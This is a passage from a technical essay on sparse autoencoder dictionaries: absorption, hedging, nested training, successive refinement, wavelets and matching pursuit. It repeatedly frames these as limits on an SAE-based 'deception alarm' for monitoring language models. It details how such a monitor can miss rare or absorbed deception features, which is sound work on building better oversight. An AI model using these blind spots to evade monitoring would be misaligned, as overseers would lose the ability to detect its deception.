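where the minimum and maximum are over tokens on which the first latent is off. Let the first latent stand for "dog" and the second for "labrador". Whenever the dog latent is off, the labrador latent is off too, so the fraction is always −1 and the interval shrinks to a single point. The condition then requires $\cos\theta = 1$, which means that both latents have the same direction. In other words, an optimal latent never turns on only while another latent with a different direction is active.

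A dictionary can avoid the conflict by splitting "dog" into breeds, which exclude one another. It can also use absorption, so that the general latent means "a dog of some breed without its own latent". Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one latent covers whatever the specific latents don't. A companion condition on the residual applies to the narrower dictionary. If "labrador" has no latent, an optimal dog latent must include some of the labrador direction, an effect called hedging.

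Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. But if the labrador latent fires on even one token where the dog latent is off, the top of the interval rises well above 1 for a rare latent, and every angle satisfies the condition. The test therefore rules out strict hierarchies among the latents, but not near-strict ones.

Strict hierarchies did appear on text unlike the training data, such as French Wikipedia or computer code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was active. So an operator who has worked out how a deception latent relates to more specific latents on web text cannot assume that the same relations hold in conversations.

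With enough width, splitting can also continue until each data point has its own latent. Suppose a token needs two active latents that point in different directions. A third latent that points in the direction of their sum can replace both with a smaller total activation, because one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. With unlimited width, the dictionary can repeat this for every token, so Dorrell concludes that one latent per data point is an optimal solution. Fewer latents are enough if many tokens lie on the same line from the SAE's fixed offset, or so close to the offset that they need no latent.

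Real dictionaries are far from this limit, which depends on ignoring the bits needed to name extra latents. Counting those bits would stop endless splitting, as the extreme GPT-2 dictionary illustrates, but it would not stop absorption, which needs only the parent and child latents.

Tests on real dictionaries also show no steady gain from width. Leask and colleagues measured how well the single best latent could classify texts in eight datasets, for instance by language or review sentiment. Accuracy rose with width on some datasets but not others. They conclude that no single width gives a complete set of basic features, and recommend trying several widths for each task. For a deception alarm, a narrow dictionary may have the better general latent, while only a wide one has latents for rarer kinds of deception.

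### Reading groups of latents

Since absorption leaves the information in the dictionary, an operator can try to recover it by combining several latents. This works well for simple splits. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase L. A classifier that used both had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than one that used only the better latent.

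Absorbed cases are harder to recover because each absorbing latent may cover only one word. Chanin and colleagues gave their classifier up to 15 latents, but after the second, each additional latent improved the score for the letter L by less than 0.01. Closing all the gaps in a first-letter feature might take a group of hundreds of latents.

Finding the members is also difficult, although the directions of specific latents contain traces of general features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it broke down the latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". But the second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the dictionary's directions. In the first-letter experiments, most absorbing latents had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 dimensions,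 so among 16,000 random directions, more than a hundred would exceed 0.05 by chance. Selecting latents by similarity alone would therefore bring in many unrelated ones.

The latents in a group may also change with context. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". In artificial data, when the dictionary was wide enough, adjectives added latents and left the noun's original ones in place. In language models, a substantial part of the original latents disappeared. Some of this loss may come from the model itself, since it can represent a noun differently after an adjective. Either way, a group that an operator chooses from short, plain examples of deception may not be the group that fires in a long conversation.

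Another option is to ignore the latents' activations and project the model's activation onto the general latent's direction. In the derivation, this projection is 1 on every token with the parent, with or without the child, so the gap disappears. In a real model, other features overlap with that direction and add noise. The method is also just a linear probe whose direction comes from the dictionary, and in the earlier comparison on deception, classifiers did no better with latents than with raw activations.

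An operator who prefers to keep the latents could flag deception whenever the general latent or any known specific latent fires. The general latent would cover kinds of deception too rare to have their own latents, and the specific latents would fill the gaps they had caused. This method could still miss a kind of deception common enough to have its own latent if nobody has yet recognized that the latent represents deception.

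## Can one dictionary be cut to any size without loss?

An operator might want a narrow dictionary for its general deception latent and a wide one for its latents for rarer kinds of deception. Training both takes extra compute, and the latents in one may not match those in the other. One wide dictionary could replace both if its first few thousand latents also worked as a good narrow dictionary. Information theorists have studied the same problem for codes measured in bits. They call a source successively refinable if an encoder can describe it roughly, add detail later, and at every stage be as accurate as the best code designed for that number of bits.

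### A Gaussian number in one, two and three bits

Equitz and Cover start with a single number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. With one bit, the best encoder records whether the number is positive, and the decoder outputs 0.80 or −0.80, giving an average squared error of 0.363. With two bits, the best encoder divides the number line at −0.98, 0 and 0.98, which lowers the error to 0.117. Because 0 is still a boundary, the encoder can keep the first bit unchanged and add the second after it.

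The best three-bit encoder divides the line at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. It doesn't use the two-bit boundary at 0.98, so an encoder that has already sent the best two bits cannot reach the best three-bit description by adding one more. It can only split each of its four intervals, which gives an error of 0.0348 instead of 0.0345. The increase in error is under 1%, but avoiding it requires knowing in advance that a third bit will follow.

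For long sequences of independent Gaussian numbers, even this loss disappears. Reducing the error from the variance $\sigma^2$ to $D_1$ takes $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/D_1)$ bits per number. What remains behaves like a new Gaussian source with variance $D_1$, so the bits for a further reduction to $D_2$ add up exactly:

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D_1} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{D_1}{D_2} = \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D_2}.$$

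Encoding in stages also takes less computation. To describe 20 numbers with two bits per number, a one-stage encoder compares them with $2^{40}$ candidate sequences, or about a trillion. A two-stage encoder that uses one bit per number in each stage needs only about two million comparisons.

### When refinement costs nothing

Let $\hat X_1$ be the best description at error $D_1$, and $\hat X_2$ the best description at the smaller error $D_2$. Equitz and Cover prove that refining the first into the second costs no extra bits if and only if the two can satisfy

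$$p(\hat x_1, \hat x_2 \mid x) = p(\hat x_2 \mid x)\; p(\hat x_1 \mid \hat x_2).$$

In other words, $X \to \hat X_2 \to \hat X_1$ is a Markov chain, so someone who has the fine description could produce the coarse one without looking at the original again. Koshelev showed around 1980 that this condition is sufficient, and Equitz and Cover later showed that it is also necessary (No, Ingber and Weissman, 2015, *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff*).

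The condition holds for Gaussian sources under squared error and for Laplacian sources (which have a sharper peak and heavier tails) under absolute error. It also holds for any finite set of symbols if the distortion is the probability of getting a symbol wrong. For the earlier source with symbol probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, an encoder can send 0.40 bits per symbol for an error of 19%, add 0.70 bits to reach 3%, and add another 0.24 bits to remove the remaining errors. The total is 1.34 bits, the same as for an encoder that removes all errors in one step.

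The model of independent on-off features is refinable too. As the bit budget grows, the best error for each feature never rises, so the encoder can refine each feature separately without wasting bits. Among features of equal strength, the common ones receive bits first. "Without loss" therefore refers to the average error. A reader who stops early gets the lowest possible average error for the bits received, but may still have no information about a rare deception feature.

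### When refinement does cost something

Chow and Berger (1997) showed in *Failure of successive refinement for symmetric Gaussian mixtures* that refinement fails under squared error even for an equal mixture of two bell curves with the same width. A feature that is on half the time and varies a little in strength would have this distribution.

Equitz and Cover's counterexample makes the reason for failure easier to see. A source produces 2 with probability 10%, and otherwise produces 1 or 3 with equal probability. The distortion is the distance between the true value and the output. With almost no bits, the best code often outputs 2, because 2 is never off by more than 1. Once the permitted error falls below about 0.77, the best code outputs only 1 or 3. It starts using 2 again below about 0.13, when it has enough bits to report the middle value accurately. The best coarse description contains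 information that a description made only of 1s and 3s lacks, so the Markov condition fails. The middle value somewhat resembles a general latent that works well in a small dictionary and disappears when a larger one splits it.

*All sources are nearly successively refinable* (Lastras and Berger, 2001) proves that this loss is limited, however. Under squared error, some code stays within half a bit per sample of the optimum at every stage. If the first stage must be perfectly efficient, the second loses at most one bit per sample. Half a bit is little for a number described with ten bits, but a sparse code uses far fewer bits per number. If the bound allowed half a bit for each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 activation, the loss could reach 384 bits per token, over a quarter of the 1,405 bits in the earlier example.

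An operator who cares about one feature more than the average may be unable to refine a code without loss, even with Gaussian sources. *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria* (Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues) studies two correlated Gaussian quantities with a separate error limit on each. When the limits are loose, the best code describes both quantities with a single number, much as a hedged latent mixes two features. A more precise single number can refine this description without loss only if the mixing proportions stay the same. If the first stage is weighted towards one quantity and the second towards the other, the best mixture changes and some of the earlier bits are wasted. The loss reaches 0.161 bits in ordinary cases, and 0.5 bits when a stage need not describe one of the quantities. Deciding after the fact that deception matters can therefore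 take more bits than planning for it from the start.

### From bits to latents

The theorem does not apply directly to dictionaries, because it is stated in bits rather than latents and allows long blocks, whereas an SAE encodes one token at a time. A general refinement decoder can also reinterpret the first message once the second arrives, while an SAE decoder can only add the later latents' contributions to the earlier ones. By analogy, though, a dictionary can be cut without loss if the best small dictionary is part of the best large one.

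Under the width rule, one dictionary can always be cut to any smaller size without loss, because doubling the width keeps the same features and adds the next ones in order of $pa^2$. Feature splitting is a sign that separately trained dictionaries do not extend one another in this way.

The parent-child example shows where the loss comes from. If the child accompanies a fraction $q$ of its parent's firings, the best one-latent dictionary hedges, with an error of $q - q^2$ per parent firing. With two latents, a clean dictionary (one latent per feature) and an absorbed one can both reconstruct perfectly. If the child's latent is then removed, the clean dictionary misses only the child, for an error of $q$. The absorbed dictionary has an error of $2q$, because its parent latent doesn't fire on tokens with the child and both features are lost there.

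| Share of parent firings with the child ($q$) | Best one-latent dictionary | Cut from a clean dictionary | Cut from an absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |

When a child feature is rare, cutting a clean dictionary loses almost nothing, because even the best narrow dictionary could hardly have represented that feature. Cutting an absorbed dictionary is worse for both the alarm and the average error. If a latent for flattery has taken over cases from a general deception latent, removing the flattery latent does not return those cases to the general one, so the alarm misses flattery altogether.

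### How nested training prevents the handover

Nested or Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian dolls, address this by training for several sizes at once. In the version by Bussmann and colleagues, the experimenter chooses sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last is the full width. The SAE encodes each token once. It then reconstructs the activation $n$ times, using the first $m_1$ latents, the first $m_2$, and so on. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

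$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|x - \hat x_{m_i}\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where $\hat x_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents and the last term helps to prevent dead latents. On Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

Bussmann and colleagues use BatchTopK to choose the active latents. It keeps the $B \times K$ largest activations in a batch of $B$ tokens, so a complicated token can use more than $K$ latents and a simple one fewer. After training, they use a fixed threshold instead, so that which latents are active for a token does not depend on the rest of its batch.

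In a nested SAE, the small dictionary might contain the parent's latent while only the full one contains the child's. On a token with both features, the full dictionary can then reconstruct the activation perfectly with or without absorption. But if absorption stops the parent's latent from firing, the small dictionary outputs nothing and its error rises from 1 to 2. With an L1 penalty on the full code, absorption reduces the penalty by $0.59\lambda$, so it lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds 1.7. A penalty that large would shrink an ordinary activation of 1 to about 0.15. In a standard SAE, absorption lowers the loss for any positive $\lambda$. In a nested SAE with TopK or BatchTopK, the latent that replaces the inactive parent latent must make up for its absence at every dictionary size.

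Bussmann and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with a tree of features in 20 dimensions, giving each SAE as many latents as there were features. In the standard SAE, parent latents turned off when their children were active. The nested SAE recovered directions close to the true ones, and its parent latents stayed on. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a nested dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a general latent for female words that fired on both names.

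They then trained nested SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens and compared them with other designs. The results with 40 active latents per token were as follows.

| Measure | Nested | Ordinary BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed for one first letter | 1 | 3 |

Nested training also took about 50% longer. When the language model ran on the reconstructed activations, its loss was similar for the two designs, especially with more active latents. The nested latents were better at isolating single concepts, such as a person's profession or gender. But in a small chess model, nested SAEs performed about as well as the others at low L0 and slightly worse at high L0.

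The choice of sizes and weights involves a tradeoff between reconstruction and absorption. Using three sizes instead of five improved reconstruction in the language model but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly but worsened reconstruction and interpretability. Giving less weight to the small sizes made the language model's loss match that of BatchTopK, but again increased absorption.

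### Small inner dictionaries still hedge

Chanin and colleagues argue that nested training reduces absorption but increases hedging, because the inner part of a nested SAE is a narrow dictionary and narrow dictionaries hedge. Training the small dictionary favours a parent latent that includes some of each child, even though a pure one would work better in the full dictionary.

The same problem arises in the theory of absorption in *HiPACE* (2026). The paper acknowledges that its argument for nested training needs an extra assumption that the first latent points along the parent. This does not hold automatically, because the average activation in its data model points along the parent plus a small amount of every child. If the assumption does hold, a child's latent is worth activating only when the squared error it removes exceeds the penalty for one more active latent. A weak child would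 then be lost even though its parent is kept.

Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. They gave each dictionary size a weight $\beta$ to make the two effects cancel. In artificial data with one parent and three children, the SAE hedged when the inner dictionary had a very large weight and absorbed when it had none. At a weight of 0.25, it learned nearly perfect latents.

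They also tested this on Gemma 2 2B, with five sizes from 128 to 32,768 latents and ten training runs per setting. Setting each size's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger size gave better results than equal weights or a standard SAE on several measures, including classification with few latents, while absorption stayed low. One measure of concept removal was better with higher weights for the small sizes, and they could not explain why. No single weight can balance hedging against absorption for every parent and child, because hedging depends on how often the two occur together. Hedging is very small for a rare child, so a weight that suits common children could leave too much absorption for rare ones.

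### Sorting a trained dictionary

An ordinary SAE can also be cut after training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard sort its latents by their average squared activation and keep the first $G$. Reordering the latents changes nothing in the full dictionary. They also reduce the number of active latents in proportion to $G$.

They compared this with nested training on layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million training tokens. At every size they tested, the nested SAE had lower reconstruction error and did less harm to the language model's predictions. Its reconstructions also better preserved the distances between activations. Sorting its latents improved the nested SAE further.

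The sorted ordinary SAE was easier to interpret than the nested one. Another language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples, then used it to predict the latent's activations on new text. Its predictions were less accurate for the nested latents than for ordinary TopK latents, but about as accurate as for Gemma Scope. Within the nested dictionary, the average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.74 for the innermost part and 0.57 for the whole. Bussmann and colleagues found no such disadvantage on layer 12 with a different language model as judge, so nested training may not generally make latents harder to interpret.

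The two studies also differ on whether a cut dictionary is as good as one trained at the smaller size. Peter and Søgaard found that moderate cuts performed about as well as training from scratch, and sometimes better. Bussmann and colleagues compared a nested SAE with five separate BatchTopK SAEs, one for each size, and found that the separate SAEs explained more of the variance every time. The second comparison is the better test because it matched both width and L0, and it suggests that training one dictionary for several sizes makes it slightly worse than dictionaries trained separately.

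A sorted dictionary works less well after a deep cut. When Peter and Søgaard cut dictionaries to 16,000 or 10,000 latents, one that started with 32,000 did better than one that started with 65,000. They attribute this to feature splitting. If eleven latents share the cases of one feature equally, each has about an eleventh of the feature's squared activation, so the sort ranks each latent like a feature that is eleven times rarer. A general deception feature that has split into ten kinds could therefore lose all of its latents, even if deception as a whole is common enough to keep.

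Information theory has a similar contrast between planned and unplanned cuts. In *Bit Steal*, Cohen, Draper and colleagues (2003) studied systems that must shorten an existing code not designed for shortening. For squared error and fine descriptions, they found that such shortening is at most half a bit worse than planned refinement, or a factor of two in error. This bound applies to the average, so it does not protect any one feature.

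### Rare features go first

Sorting by squared activation ranks latents by roughly $pa^2$, so a feature that is a thousand times rarer must be about 32 times as strong to rank equally. Nested training produces a similar order without an explicit sort. With five sizes, a latent in the first group helps reduce all five reconstruction errors, while a latent in the last group helps reduce only one. Under the assumptions of the width rule, the sum of the errors is smallest when the features with the largest $pa^2$ are in the earliest groups.

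The nested SAE that Bussmann and colleagues compared with separate dictionaries follows this pattern. Its L0 rose from 22 for the smallest part to 32 for the whole, which gives the approximate activity of each group.

| Group of latents | Active per token | How often an average latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| First 2,304 | 22 | Once in 105 tokens |
| Next 2,304 | 3 | Once in 770 tokens |
| Next 4,608 | 2 | Once in 2,300 tokens |
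| Next 9,216 | 2 | Once in 4,600 tokens |
| Last 18,432 | 3 | Once in 6,100 tokens |

Cutting this dictionary in half removes only 3 of the 32 latents active on an average token, but the removed half contains the latents that activate least often. An operator who checks only the reconstruction error could easily think the cut is worthwhile.

If the cutoff measured in Sonnet also applied to the nested dictionary with 65,536 latents, the full dictionary would cover concepts that occur more often than about once in 65,000 tokens. Its first 2,048 latents would cover only those occurring more often than about once in 2,000 tokens. A kind of deception occurring once in 50,000 tokens would have a latent in the full dictionary but would lose it if the operator dropped the last group. The cut removes the same latents for every token, whereas a wavelet code for images can keep different details in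 each image.

If the cut removes the latent for a rare kind of deception, whether the remaining latents still detect it depends on how the dictionary learned the general feature. In a nested dictionary, a general deception latent should still fire on the rare kind, because training required it to work without the later latents. In a sorted ordinary dictionary, the general latent may not fire on the rare kind because of absorption. Neither method helps if the rare kind shares no general feature with the others.

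An operator who has already identified a rare deception latent can exempt it from the cut, though it takes up one place in the dictionary. Sorting then affects only latents whose importance nobody has recognised.

### Later hierarchical designs

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training favours broad, frequent features in the early latents but does not guarantee that the same useful features appear in every training run or at every level of sparsity. A deception latent that survives a cut in one run might therefore be removed by the same cut in another.

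A nested SAE can also distort features at the same level of a hierarchy. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel et al., 2025) tested several designs on 20 artificial features, including three parents with three children each. The nested SAE kept parents and children apart, but it made siblings point away from one another more than they should. The paper's own design, MP-SAE, selects latents one at a time according to what remains unexplained. It recovered both the parent-child and the sibling structure unless features at the same level overlapped strongly.

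MP-SAE lets an operator change L0, the number of active latents per token, after training, because each further latent it selects leaves the error the same or lower. On image models, TopK SAEs sometimes got worse when they used more active latents than in training. Lowering MP-SAE's L0 does not make the dictionary narrower, however, and stopping early on a token still drops the latents it would have selected last.

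None of these designs records which specific latents belong to a general one, a criticism *Tree SAE* (2026) makes of nested SAEs and MP-SAE. Plascencia describes another recent design that learns the links between parent and child latents along with the latents themselves, producing a set of trees instead of a flat list. If such links proved reliable, an operator could use them to find the rare children of a general deception latent and keep them when cutting the dictionary, regardless of their squared activation.

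## Does choosing features for each input protect rare ones?

Cutting latents from a dictionary removes them for every token, including the few on which a rare feature is strong. An SAE that keeps its full width but limits L0 chooses latents for each token, so a rare feature competes only with the other features on that token. Engineers face the same choice when they compress images and sound, and their mathematics shows what choosing for each input can and cannot preserve.

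### A spike among eight samples

A multiresolution analysis describes a signal as a coarse approximation plus successive layers of detail. Mallat, in *A Theory for Multiresolution Signal Decomposition* (1989), starts from the set $V_j$ of all possible approximations at resolution $2^j$. The sets are nested,

$$V_0 \subset V_1 \subset V_2 \subset \dots,$$

because a finer approximation must contain everything needed to compute a coarser one. The detail at each level is the part of the finer approximation that is at right angles to the coarser set.

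In Mallat's simplest example, an approximation is constant on intervals of equal length, and halving the intervals gives the next level. This leads to the Haar wavelet basis, which has eight components for a signal of eight samples. One measures the overall average and one the difference between the two halves. Two more compare the quarters within each half, and the last four compare neighbouring samples. All have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so their squared coefficients add up to the signal's energy (the sum of its squared samples).

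Suppose the signal is a single spike, (8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with an energy of 64. Only four coefficients are nonzero.

| Component | Coefficient | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight samples | 2.83 | 8 |
| First half against second half | 2.83 | 8 |
| First quarter against second quarter | 4.00 | 16 |
| First sample against second sample | 5.66 | 32 |

Half of the energy is in the finest detail. A code that always keeps the four coarsest coefficients, one of which is zero here, retains 32 of the 64 units of energy and reconstructs the signal as (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). This halves the spike's height and spreads it over two samples. A code that keeps the two largest coefficients retains 48 units and reconstructs the signal as (6, −2, −2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the spike is still easy to find.

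### Choosing before or after seeing the signal

DeVore (1998), in *Nonlinear approximation*, gives the error of both methods. Let $f_k$ be the $k$th coefficient in an order fixed in advance, and $\gamma_k$ the $k$th largest in absolute value. If a code keeps $n$ coefficients, its squared error is

$$\sum_{k>n} f_k^2 \ \text{ (fixed order)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{k>n} \gamma_k^2 \ \text{ (largest first)}.$$

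The second sum is never larger than the first, and it does not depend on where the large coefficients fall in the order. As DeVore points out, large coefficients in the fine detail do no harm as long as there are few of them.

Weidmann and Vetterli note that a code for Gaussian signals chooses its components in advance from average statistics, whereas a wavelet code can choose a different set for each signal. If one signal in a million has a spike and the rest are smooth, the fixed code will use coarse components, because those are best on average, and blur every spike.

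Better statistics would not solve this. Suppose every signal has one spike of height 8, equally likely to be at any of eight positions. A component of length 1 captures an average energy of 8, whatever its shape, so any four fixed orthogonal components retain 32 on average. Sending only the sample that contains the spike, chosen separately for each signal, retains all 64.

If the components are chosen after seeing the input, the code must also record which ones were chosen, so that the decoder can reconstruct the input. Mallat (1998) therefore counts $M$ indexes as well as $M$ values for $M$ coefficients. In the Haar example, the two largest coefficients take four numbers, as many as the four coarsest. But an index among eight takes only 3 bits, which is usually less than a value takes.

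### What this means for a dictionary

A dictionary's width determines which features it can describe at all, and its L0 limits how many it can describe on one token. A wide dictionary with a small L0 can therefore keep a rare but strong feature that a narrow dictionary would miss at any L0.

Suppose every token has 20 common features of strength 1, and one token in a million also has a deception feature of strength 3. All the features are at right angles to each other. The narrow dictionary in the table has a latent for every common feature, and the wide one also has a latent for deception.

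| Dictionary | Active latents allowed | Average squared error | Deception detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 | 0.000009 | Never |
| Wide | 5 | 15 | Always |

On the token with deception, the wide dictionary keeps the latent for deception and four common latents. It reconstructs ordinary tokens badly, so an operator who compared only average errors would choose the dictionary that cannot detect deception. In this example, the wide dictionary is assumed to have clean latents already. Training it with such a low L0 would probably mix them, so it would be safer to train with a higher L0 and lower it afterwards.

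The comparison with wavelets fails because an SAE has to learn each direction from examples. All Haar details are shifted and scaled copies of one function, and Mallat, in *Multiresolution Approximations and Wavelet Orthonormal Bases of L2(R)*, proves that wavelets built this way form a complete basis. A Haar code can therefore describe a spike at a position where none has occurred before. In an SAE, a rare feature gets a latent only if its $pa^2$ is large enough. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries already chose their latents token by token, and they still missed most concepts below the cutoff frequency.

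A learned dictionary is complete in a weaker sense if its directions span the activation space. Some combination of them can then rebuild any activation, including one that contains a feature with no latent of its own. For example, no single component of the Haar basis represents "a spike in the first sample", but four together reproduce it exactly. Each of the four also responds to spikes elsewhere. An SAE could likewise reconstruct deception from latents for other things, leaving no single latent for the alarm to monitor.

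### Competition on one token

Even if a feature has its own latent, TopK keeps it only when it is among the $k$ strongest on a token. In the example above, TopK would always drop a deception feature of strength 0.5 because the common features are stronger. The strength a feature needs also varies from token to token, so an alarm tested on short, simple lies may fail on a token with many other strong features.

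Competition also makes the latent less valuable to training. If $k$ other latents would otherwise be active, a feature of strength $a$ has to displace one of them. Let $b$ be the strength of the weakest. With features at right angles, the deception latent then lowers the average squared error by

$$p\,(a^2 - b^2)$$

instead of $pa^2$. For the feature of strength 3 this is a loss of only 11%, but a feature that is always weaker than $b$ gains nothing from having a latent. A low L0 can therefore keep a weak feature out of the dictionary as well as silence it on a token.

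A BatchTopK dictionary avoids part of the problem because its fixed threshold does not depend on which other features are active on the token. An operator who has already found the deception latent in a TopK dictionary can also read its score before TopK selection. Neither method makes a weak signal clear. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths vary more in *SynthSAEBench*, their set of artificial data, every type of SAE became worse at detecting when features were active, because overlap with other features could easily hide weak activations.

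### Matching pursuit

Some of this competition is unnecessary. If two latents have similar directions, one feature can give both a high score and take up two places. Choosing the largest coefficients is optimal for wavelets because their components are at right angles, but the directions in an SAE overlap. According to Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994), in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, finding the best combination from such a dictionary is NP-hard, which in practice rules out exact search in large ones. They use a greedy method, matching pursuit, instead.

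MP-SAE, the design from *From Flat to Hierarchical*, uses matching pursuit as its encoder. It starts with the whole activation (minus a fixed offset) as the residual $r_0$, then repeats

$$j = \arg\max_i\; w_i^\top r_t, \qquad z = w_j^\top r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - z\,w_j,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, with length 1. Each step finds the latent that best matches the residual and subtracts its contribution. What is left is at right angles to the latent just chosen, so the squared error falls by exactly $z^2$. On the Haar spike, the method would choose the finest detail first, because it orders components by size and not by scale.

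Suppose the directions for praise and flattery have a cosine similarity of 0.8, deception is at right angles to both, and a token contains praise of strength 2 and deception of strength 1. If each latent is scored by its dot product with the activation, praise scores 2, flattery 1.6 and deception 1. With $k = 2$, TopK chooses praise and flattery. Matching pursuit chooses praise, subtracts it, and then chooses deception, because only deception is left. An ordinary SAE can learn encoder weights that reduce such false matches, so matching pursuit's advantage may be smaller in practice. Matching pursuit would still drop deception if the token also contained another feature that was stronger than deception and at right angles to all three directions.

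In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied the order in which latents were selected for images of handwritten digits, using 1,000 latents with 10 active per image. The first latents selected tended to represent whole digit shapes, and later ones added pen strokes. Latents with high average activations were used slightly less often than others, which is encouraging for features that are rare but strong. However, all the latents were active about equally often, each in roughly one of every 100 images, so the experiment provides little evidence about much rarer patterns.

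### Hierarchies in artificial data and in language models

MP-SAE's clearest success was recovering parents, children and siblings in an artificial tree of 20 features. This tested hierarchy rather than rarity, because each child appeared in about 4% of the three million training samples, or about 120,000 times. *From Flat to Hierarchical* also let MP-SAE keep selecting latents until there was almost nothing left to reconstruct, while the other designs had to average 1.36 active latents. This difference may partly explain why MP-SAE avoided absorption.

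When selections are limited, matching pursuit favors absorption, as TopK does. Suppose the child's latent has absorbed the parent's direction, and a token contains both features at strength 1. The child latent matches the token with a score of 1.41, compared with 1 for the parent latent, so matching pursuit selects the child latent first. That leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the parent latent does not fire on that token.

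*Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compared matching pursuit SAEs (MP-SAEs) with BatchTopK and nested SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, at L0 values of about 85 and 265. The MP-SAEs, which had 32,000 latents, reconstructed activations best at both levels. But they had much more absorption than the other designs, and classifiers that read 1 or 16 latents did worse with them across more than 140 datasets. Chanin cautions that the analysis was not rigorous. None of the MP-SAE latents were dead, which could leave more room for rare features, but the test did not measure how rare a concept could be and still get a latent.

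Experiments with known features suggest why good reconstruction did not help. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies among them. MP-SAEs again had the lowest reconstruction error, but their latents matched the true features poorly. When the same features were packed into fewer dimensions, and so overlapped more, MP-SAEs explained more of the variance even as their latents became less accurate, while the other designs explained less. MP-SAEs seem to use chance overlaps between directions to rebuild activations from latents for the wrong features, much as the Haar basis rebuilds a spike from components that do not represent it.

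Matching pursuit poses a particular risk for rare features. After subtracting the strong features, it may reach a deception feature that has no latent and reconstruct part of it from several unrelated latents. This shrinks the residual, which removes evidence that the dictionary lacks the feature, and nothing alerts the operator. The rarest features in *SynthSAEBench* were set to occur about once in 2,000 samples, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen to a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens.

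Some evidence suggests that subtracting strong features reveals useful weaker ones. *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained SAEs on models that represent images and captions in a shared space. Ordinary SAEs mostly learned separate latents for images and captions, while MP-SAE learned more latents that responded to both. The paper suggests that the shared content stands out once the first selections have explained what is specific to images or text. A deception feature that is weaker than the features for a conversation's topic and style might benefit in the same way, if the dictionary has a latent for it.

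Matching pursuit is also slow, because each selection takes as much computation as the full encoding step of an ordinary SAE. At an L0 of 85, an alarm that used it would do about 85 times as much encoding work on every token. Some of the Gemma dictionaries took Chanin about 24 hours to train, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE. Chanin suggests combining matching pursuit with nested training to reduce absorption. That might keep a general deception latent active, but common features would still fill the earliest positions in nested training.

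## How can one tell whether a feature has survived?

A small reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary has kept any particular feature. On synthetic data, matching pursuit reconstructed activations accurately using latents for the wrong features. If a feature is rare, losing it also barely changes the error.

### What an average hides

Suppose a deception feature is active on one token in a million and carries 2% of the energy of that token's activation. If the dictionary loses the feature completely, the unexplained share of variance rises by about $10^{-6} \times 0.02$, or 2 in 100 million. SAE papers usually give explained variance to the nearest percentage point, which is 500,000 times as large as this rise and so too coarse to show the loss.

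Checking the size of the residual on the token itself may not help either. Shi and colleagues note that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could be unexplained on average, and another 2% on one token would not stand out.

The direction of the activation is much more informative. If the other 98% of the energy were spread evenly across the 2,304 dimensions of an activation in Gemma 2 2B, each direction would hold about 0.04%, and the deception feature would stand out by about seven standard deviations along its own direction. Real activations are less even, so the margin would probably be smaller. Still, a test along one direction can detect a feature that has no visible effect on the average.

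Averages over latents have the same weakness. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) points out that a reconstruction score can be 0.99 even when 5% of the latents behave incorrectly, as long as the others compensate.

### How many examples a test needs

If a feature occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the operator needs about $3/p$ tokens of random text to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is three million tokens for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens, and three billion for one that occurs once in a billion.

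Seeing a latent fire once is weak evidence that it fires reliably. If it fires on all $n$ known cases, the operator can be 95% confident only that it catches at least a fraction $0.05^{1/n}$ of cases in general. This lower bound is about 55% for five cases and reaches 90% at 29 cases. Finding 29 cases of the one-in-a-million feature in random text would take about 29 million tokens, so in practice the operator has to collect or write the examples.

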